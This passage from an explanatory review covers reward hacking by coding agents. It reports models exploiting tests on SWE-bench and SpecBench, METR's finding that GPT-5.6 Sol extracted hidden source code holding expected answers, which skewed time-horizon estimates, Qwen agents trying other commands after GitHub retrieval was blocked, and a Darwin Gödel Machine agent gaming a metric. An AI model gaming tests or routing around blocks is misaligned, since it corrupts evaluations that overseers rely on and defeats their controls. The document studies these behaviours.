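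The SWE-bench rates contain some error. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test files. A model that repaired a broken file might have counted as cheating, while one that left it alone could not have passed. The faults could therefore have made the rates too high or too low.

Later studies give mixed results on whether more capable models exploit tests more often. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, but newer Claude models did so less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time. It found far more exploits on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, but included only nine ambiguous problems. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents visible tests for separate features and withheld others that combined those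 features. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but smaller models did worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary failure, since a weaker model could build each feature honestly and still fail to make them work together.

Rogero also concludes that the evidence on how often exploits occur is mixed, but argues that they have become more sophisticated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns about the dangers of AI, so the selection of cases may not be neutral, but several of them come from the developers themselves. When the Qwen developers blocked some commands for retrieving material from the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands, much as Krcah's jumping creatures found another loophole after one was closed.

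### When exploits distort a measurement

Exploits can make it difficult to tell what a model can do. METR usually summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted such attempts.

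| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

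Counting every exploit as a failure can understate a model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting exploits as successes credits it with work it did not do. The lowest figure is probably the most informative if models exploit tasks mainly when they can't solve them. Rogero cites a benchmark that suggests they do, in which some models exploited only the harder versions of the tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. METR also judged from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

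### Evolving coding agents with the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine brings language models back to artificial evolution. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. Only the program evolved, while the language model stayed the same. The system worked as follows:

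1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance.
2. The parent examined records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposed an improvement.
3. It edited its own program to produce a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent on a benchmark and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

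After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks in the test, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler versions. When the first agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents, so ordinary selection might have discarded them, but the archive kept them. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also considers how well an agent's descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026)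 describes this as a measure of productivity for a whole branch of the family tree.

The gains do not seem to come from loopholes in one benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2%. When the researchers replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the first agent's 20%. Zhang and colleagues also report that one agent improved its score on a metric without solving the problem the metric was supposed to measure.

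### Loopholes and complex behaviour from the same reward

Explicit objectives can produce both complex behaviour and loopholes. In hide-and-seek, the same reward led to shelters, teamwork and box surfing. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced both useful tools and a case of gaming. For four of Pan's nine flawed proxies, larger networks did not lead to low true reward. Loopholes can also be complex, since finding a hidden answer in a scoring program's memory takes considerable skill.

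In AI training, as in artificial evolution, a loophole that earns the maximum reward can stop further progress. In hide-and-seek, opponents could adapt to an exploit and remove its advantage. When training uses a fixed set of tests, a person has to notice the exploit and repair the test.

Language models are weak evidence about whether complexity can evolve from simple beginnings, because they have already learned so much in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. Suppose one in a trillion random programs is correct, but a pretrained model writes a correct one once in 100 attempts. The first success then takes about 100 attempts instead of a trillion, even though the reward is the same. Pretraining can likewise make loopholes easier to reach, because the model has already learned how test files and scoring programs work.

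The Darwin Gödel Machine has the same advantage. Its first agent could already solve a fifth of the SWE-bench tasks, and a language model trained on human code proposed every change. Lenski's populations had neither a capable first agent nor a trained model to propose changes. The hide-and-seek agents were closer to that situation, because they had to learn from scratch how to use boxes and ramps. But people had put the boxes and ramps there and given the agents an action for locking them in place.
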